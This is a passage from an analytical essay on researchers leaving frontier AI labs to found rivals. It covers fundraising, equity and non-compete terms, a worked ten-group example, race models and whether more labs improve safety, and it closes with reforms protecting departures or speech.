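| Mirendil | Probably about three-quarters of an ordinary grant | Unknown | Unclear |

Well-known founders can now raise much more money than before. Anthropic's first round relied mostly on a few rich individuals and raised $124 million. Discovery Loop raised almost ten times as much, and more investors wanted to take part than it had room for. Recruiting doesn't seem to have been a problem either, since it received thousands of job applications within a day of its launch. The amounts still vary widely, and Thinking Machines raised 40 times as much as Inherent.

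The cost of competing at the frontier has grown too. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents show $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Discovery Loop's first round is about 0.3% of that. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because those leases run for years and also serve Anthropic's customers, while a new lab needs only enough computing power to test its ideas. Dean says Discovery Loop already runs experiments on the scale of much larger organisations, though he has a reason to promote the lab because he is trying to recruit. A new lab can start with $1 billion, but it can't match Anthropic's computing power without raising far more.

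Chip suppliers can influence which labs grow. Nvidia invested in both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and Alphabet also backed Safe Superintelligence, which uses Google's chips. Ilya Sutskever testified at trial that without funding "there is no big computer", as quoted in WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

### People who went back

A new lab in California can't use non-competes either, so its founders may leave as easily as they left their previous employers. In January 2026, Thinking Machines parted ways with its chief technology officer and co-founder, Barret Zoph. OpenAI announced the same day that Zoph was returning, along with Luke Metz, another co-founder, and their colleague Sam Schoenholz. A third co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta, and Daniel Gross had left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in mid-2025.

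Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion six months before Zoph and Metz left, so a lack of money for salaries can't explain their departure. An established lab can offer more computing power and shares that are easier to sell. People may also return to their old lab because they disagree with the new lab's leaders. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered to Zoph and Metz.

A whole lab can also rejoin the company its founders left. OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic the weekend after it dismissed Altman in November 2023. The merger would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge and reunited them with OpenAI within three years of the split. Sutskever testified that both Amodeis joined a call about it and that Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly.

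### The groups that never left

A list of successful splits, like a count of departures from DeepMind, understates the effect of contract terms because it omits groups that gave up before founding a company. The people on the list were also the ones contracts were least likely to stop. Sutskever and Dean could attract investors by reputation alone, and Amodei's group had lawyers and a dozen colleagues. A researcher with a mortgage, large unvested grants and no public reputation faces the same terms with far fewer advantages, so the famous founders' success in leaving is weak evidence of whether contracts would stop that researcher.

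The list omits groups that couldn't raise money, so it understates the effect of capital too. It can show which obstacles the successful labs overcame, but not which one stopped more of the groups that failed.

A few near misses have become public, usually because of something that happened later. Amodei's thoughts of quitting in 2017 were reported because he later founded a rival. The plan for OpenAI's staff to move to Microsoft became public because hundreds of them signed a letter about it. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over safety, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. A colleague with the same doubts who stayed for those two months would have had no resignation to announce.

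Researchers could find some of the missing groups by searching company registers for AI start-ups that closed without raising money, although a search for DeepMind staff would have missed Ineffable in 2025, when it was in Rose's name. Employment lawyers know how many clients asked about leaving and then stayed, but they can't reveal who those clients were. Researchers could also survey lab staff anonymously about whether they had ever discussed founding a company with colleagues, how far they got and why they stopped. People may misremember their reasons, or prefer to blame a contract when they had lost their nerve, but even rough answers would provide the first count of these unrecorded groups.

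## How far do these terms set the number of new labs, and would more be safer?

Nobody has counted the groups that considered founding a lab and then stayed, so only an invented example can show how the costs of leaving add up. In the example below, contract terms stop between two and ten of the ten groups, depending mostly on how much a delay costs. People who know the labs well disagree about whether more breakaway labs would make AI safer.

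### Ten groups that want to leave

Suppose ten dissenting groups each want to found a lab. Doing so is worth $5 million to each member of the first group, $10 million to each member of the second, and so on up to $50 million in the tenth. These figures cover both money and conviction, or M + C in the inequality M + C > E + D + L. A group leaves if the value exceeds what each member loses. A wait reduces the value itself, so if it destroys 30%, a lab worth $20 million to each member falls to $14 million.

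| What each member faces | A group leaves if it values founding above | Groups that leave |
|---|---|---|
| Loses $12 million in unvested shares | $12 million | 8 |
| The same loss, plus a year's wait that destroys 30% of the gain | $17.1 million | 7 |
| The same loss, plus a year's wait that destroys 70% of the gain | $40 million | 2 |
| Refuses to sign a promise of silence and loses $24 million in all, with no wait | $24 million | 6 |
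| Loses $24 million and waits a year, which destroys 30% of the gain | $34.3 million | 4 |
| Loses $24 million and waits a year, which destroys 70% of the gain | $80 million | 0 |

The last two rows combine a London waiting period with OpenAI's exit terms from before May 2024. No lab is known to have imposed both on the same person.

A year's wait stops one more group from leaving if it destroys 30% of the gain, and six more if it destroys 70%. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth for AI labs, so the effect of a reform is also uncertain. If the gain shrinks at a steady monthly rate (about 3% in the first case and 10% in the second), a law that cut the wait from a year to three months would raise the number of groups that leave from seven to eight in the first case and from two to seven in the second.

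If David Silver did serve out a restriction from DeepMind before he joined Ineffable Intelligence, the wait can't have hurt his fundraising much, because investors still put $1.1 billion into the company. But this is weak evidence about other founders, because investors would probably wait longer for Silver than for almost anyone else.

The even spacing of the ten groups is also an assumption. If most dissenters valued a new lab at $13 million to $17 million, even the milder wait would stop nearly all of them.

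Funding separately limits the number of new labs. If investors will back only three of the ten groups, three labs get started whether eight groups are willing to leave or seven. Contract terms then affect only which three get started, unless they deter so many groups that fewer than three still want to leave. California is probably close to this situation, since founders there don't have to wait out a non-compete and a frontier lab needs a billion dollars or more.

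### Who still leaves

People with savings or rich backers can best afford to lose $12 million. Backers would need $60 million to compensate five founders who each lost that much. That is 6% of a $1 billion round, but nearly half of the $124 million that Anthropic raised in its first round.

Curi reports that companies give the most sought-after researchers favourable vesting schedules, so these researchers may also forfeit less by leaving. In the example, if every member forfeited $6 million instead of $12 million, nine groups would leave.

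When these terms make it much harder to leave and start a rival, they also make it more likely that those who do are certain their lab is making a terrible mistake. People who think it probably is may be better judges, but they are more likely to be deterred.

Non-disparagement agreements deter dissenters more than opportunists, while forfeiting equity deters both equally. Suppose members of both groups value founding a lab at $20 million each. For opportunists, $18 million of that is money they expect to make and $2 million is the value of acting on their convictions. For dissenters, the figures are reversed. If leaving means forfeiting $12 million each, both groups leave. Now suppose they must also promise not to criticise the old lab, which halves the value of acting on their convictions because they can't tell anyone why they left. Founding a lab is still worth $19 million to each opportunist,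 so the opportunists leave, but it is worth only $11 million to each dissenter, so the dissenters stay. Refusing to sign doesn't help the dissenters if it costs each of them another $12 million in vested shares, since the total loss of $24 million would exceed the $20 million they gain by leaving.

### Does the threat of a split make the parent more careful?

Managers have a reason to listen to researchers they can't replace. Curi reports that an unnamed OpenAI investor thinks AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best scientists. Staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and the company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had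 criticised.

Staff pressure was probably only one cause. The same report says executives were adapting to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents, and OpenAI attributes its policy positions to how fast its technology is advancing.

A threat to leave influences managers only if they believe it. In the ten-group example, eight groups can credibly threaten to found a rival when members lose only their unvested shares. If a wait destroys 70% of the gain, managers could safely ignore six of those eight. But researchers can also threaten to join an existing competitor, which puts pressure on the parent without adding a lab. This argument therefore supports the freedom to leave more than it supports having more labs.

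Defenders of Anthropic's founding also argue that a careful lab improves its competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that responsible companies have an advantage in recruiting, which pushes others to improve. He also thinks a frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, and can show regulators which rules are practical. His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in its success.

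*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a forum post by CA23 (2026), calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but says it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's business, objects that similar safety frameworks at rival labs don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because all the labs faced the same pressure from regulators.

Anthropic published its policy for handling increasingly dangerous models in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and DeepMind in May 2024. OpenAI and DeepMind may have been copying Anthropic, but they may also have been responding to the British government, which had asked the labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. A practice that rivals adopted when no government was asking for it would be better evidence that one lab's safety practices spread to others.

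### Does another lab speed up the race?

The usual argument against more labs is that they compete by cutting back on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this happens. One company tests less so that it can release sooner, the others do the same, and all end up in the same relative positions with less safety than any of them wanted.

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modelled this idea in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains their model. Each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Choosing less safety raises its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, so a winner that chose 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

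How far teams cut safety depends partly on how much they would mind a rival's victory. In the model, a team that loses to a safe winner still receives 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If n teams are equally likely to win and the expected level of safety is S, each team can expect

S × [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]

When e is 0, this equals S however many teams take part, because no team minds losing and so none has a reason to take risks to win. When e is 1, it falls to S/n, and a team gets nothing unless it wins. A split caused by distrust is worrying in this model because it can raise both n and e. The founders leave because they don't trust the old lab's leaders, and then start a company whose purpose is to keep those leaders from winning.

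Shaya Zarkesh (2026) describes something similar at Anthropic in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left in the summer of 2026, partly after losing confidence that the world was better off because the company existed. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic justifies pushing ahead by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. Zarkesh argues that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI, because a more charitable view of them would make its own speed harder to defend.

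Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves AI, and by releasing models whose outputs Chinese developers learned from. Its strategy also changed. At first it was unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see faster progress as desirable.

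This is an insider's judgement rather than a measurement. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with publishing useful safety research, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying the training of its next frontier model, and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

*To regulate or not* (2019) uses a different model, in which adding teams to a race makes it more likely that at least one ignores safety and wins. If each of three labs has a 10% chance of ignoring safety, the chance that at least one does is 27%. Adding a fourth, much more careful lab, with a chance of only 1%, still raises the total to 28%. A careful newcomer can reduce the danger only by changing how the other labs behave or by winning before a reckless one does, and this calculation includes neither effect.

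New labs also start from behind, which may make it harder for them to stay careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a repeated race. Unsafe steps were faster but built up risk for the player who took them, and players took more of them when they were losing. People in a simplified game aren't companies, but the result is a reason to worry that founders' good intentions won't survive years of catching up.

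Karnofsky rejects the idea that the labs are trapped in a race they would all prefer to slow down, because he thinks too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He thinks those developers would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal and find it easier to hire. He expects progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the field. On this view, a careful lab does little to speed up a race that would happen anyway.

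That premise has weakened since Karnofsky gave the interview. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines and a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement says that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, which is the trap Karnofsky said didn't exist. The researcher Sam Marks similarly said that companies keep building partly for fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). But signatures from staff don't commit their employers, and they aren't evidence about developers whose staff didn't sign.

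Nate Soares, a prominent critic of the race to superintelligence, argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they would do it more safely than others has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason is right, but he doesn't think Anthropic's leaders are fulfilling this duty. By this standard, a founder who leaves a reckless lab should also work for rules that bind every lab, including the founder's own.

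More labs could make such rules harder to agree on. Zarkesh notes that any method of pacing development would affect each company's competitive position differently, and that each company would have to trust the others to follow it in spirit. Five labs form ten pairs that need to trust each other, and a sixth lab adds five more. A government could avoid some of this difficulty by imposing the rules, though it would still have more companies to inspect. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that some safety researchers think a small number of developers is easier to monitor.

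Neither side has established how competition affects safety in general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns about the AI race but notes that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome. A law that made labs pay for the harm their models cause would probably reduce the danger of adding another lab.

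### Variety, know-how and lost critics

With several labs, one lab's mistake about risk need not become everyone's. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of cybersecurity risks. The same month, Anthropic said its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public. The models were different, so both companies may have been right. But the episode is a reason to doubt that a lab founded over safety concerns will always be the more careful one.

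Variety among labs helps most with finding problems. If two labs each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. Independence is doubtful for spin-off labs, because founders take their old lab's methods with them and may miss the same flaws. A lab founded by outsiders might add more variety.

Variety among labs is much less useful when safety requires all of them to hold back. In early 2026, the US Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks (Axios, *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, 2026). Although OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, Anthropic's refusal mostly changed who supplied the models.

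Each split also spreads knowledge of how to build powerful models. A lab can use trade-secret law to recover files, but not the experience its former staff take with them. This spread of knowledge matters less if the founders would otherwise have taken that experience to another frontier lab, and more if the new lab guards its models badly or publishes methods that the old lab kept secret.

A new lab's good example also has to outweigh the harm that Hirschman's reasoning predicts when the old lab loses its critics. OpenAI's history suggests that this loss isn't always permanent, since OpenAI staff are again challenging their leaders in public six years after Amodei's group left. But OpenAI has also grown enormously and hired people with many different views, so a smaller lab might not recover the same way.

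Zarkesh's experience complicates Hirschman's argument. Zarkesh questioned the company while still there, but didn't recognise the full extent of their motivated reasoning until after leaving. Critics who stay may gradually become weaker critics, especially if nearly all their friends and most of their wealth depend on the lab.

### What could staff who doubt their labs' models do now?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Axios. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. The report doesn't give the share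 of staff who hold these views, and interviews with some two dozen people aren't enough to establish it.

Few of these employees have a good reason to found a frontier lab. Those who want training to stop would have to train frontier models themselves. Jacob Coxon had already moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and he left the industry when he lost faith in Anthropic too, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). People with his views could instead start an organisation that tests other companies' models, which costs far less and doesn't add another frontier developer.

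Employees who think the models can be made safe would lose access to the ones that worry them if they resigned, because those models exist only inside the two companies. A new lab would have to build something equally dangerous before it could study the same failures. Staying is probably more useful for these employees as long as their managers listen to them.

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI could threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. California law allows it, and both companies depend on scarce specialists. But in 2023 Microsoft had offered OpenAI's staff jobs, whereas these employees have no obvious place to go. Moving from one company to the other would be pointless, since both have the same problem. A group that could raise money for its own lab would have a more believable threat, even if its members never left.

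Equity can make people reluctant to speak as well as to leave. A researcher with $24 million in shares, half of them unvested, would lose $4.8 million if she persuaded her lab to hold back a model and the share price fell by 20% as a result. Managers might find her more persuasive because she would be arguing against her own interests. But the potential loss may also make it easier for her to convince herself that the model is safe.

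Criticizing a lab publicly doesn't require a billion dollars. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk in the days after Coxon's post. Chief executives of frontier companies then called for a slowdown, which drew more attention. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, because the labs' hacking incidents had already alarmed people. But the resignation contributed to a public debate within a week, whereas Anthropic took years to become large enough to influence its competitors.

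In response to the report, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage. If labs keep their strongest models for internal use, customers and independent researchers won't be able to test them. Outsiders would then have to rely on any inspectors the labs admit and on what employees are free to reveal.

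### Protecting speech or easing departures

Some reforms make it cheaper to found a lab, while others make it safer to speak. The table applies them to the ten-group example.

| Reform | Groups that leave | Who gains most | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a year's wait, whether through a non-compete or garden leave | 8 instead of 2 or 7 | Founders in London and other places that enforce waiting periods | More labs of every kind |
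| Stop companies from taking $12 million in vested shares from people who compete | 8 instead of 6 | Founders under Delaware law | More labs of every kind |
| Stop companies from taking $12 million in vested shares from people who refuse to promise silence | 8 instead of 6, if members insist on speaking | Departing critics, including those who found nothing | Some extra labs |
| Protect reports and public statements about serious dangers | No direct change | Critics who stay as well as those who leave | Leaks of dangerous details |

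Reforms that make founding easier would help all founders, not only careful ones. Of the seven spin-off labs compared earlier, only Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had safety as their main reason or goal. If the same proportion held among the six extra groups freed by ending a costly wait, about two would be safety-minded and four would have other aims. Someone who thinks each additional lab makes the race more dangerous could reasonably decide that gaining two careful labs doesn't justify adding four others. Karnofsky's argument supports accepting all six, because the race would continue even without the two careful labs.

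People on both sides of this dispute have reason to support protection for speech. Those who favor more splits should want founders to be able to tell recruits why they left, while those who oppose them have all the more reason to want critics to be able to object without starting a competitor. The choice between the two kinds of reform therefore doesn't depend on settling whether more labs would be safer, although a law protecting speech could still lead to some extra splits by helping dissenters find one another.

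Protection for speech needs limits. A researcher who publishes exactly how a model helped design a weapon could cause the harm she fears. The law could let her send such details to a regulator and say in public that the lab had ignored a serious danger. Whistleblower laws already distinguish between audiences in this way.

Speaking up also does little if managers listen politely and change nothing. Staff then need to be able to leave, and in California they mostly can. In London, a limit on how long they must wait before joining or founding a rival would give them similar freedom, though some of the resulting labs would have nothing to do with safety.

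A narrower reform could avoid adding a new competitor to the race. A DeepMind researcher who resigns over safety may be unable, while on garden leave, to join even a government team that tests AI models. Parliament could exempt people who leave to evaluate or regulate AI, provided they kept their old lab's secrets. They would then take their expertise to the people who check the labs.
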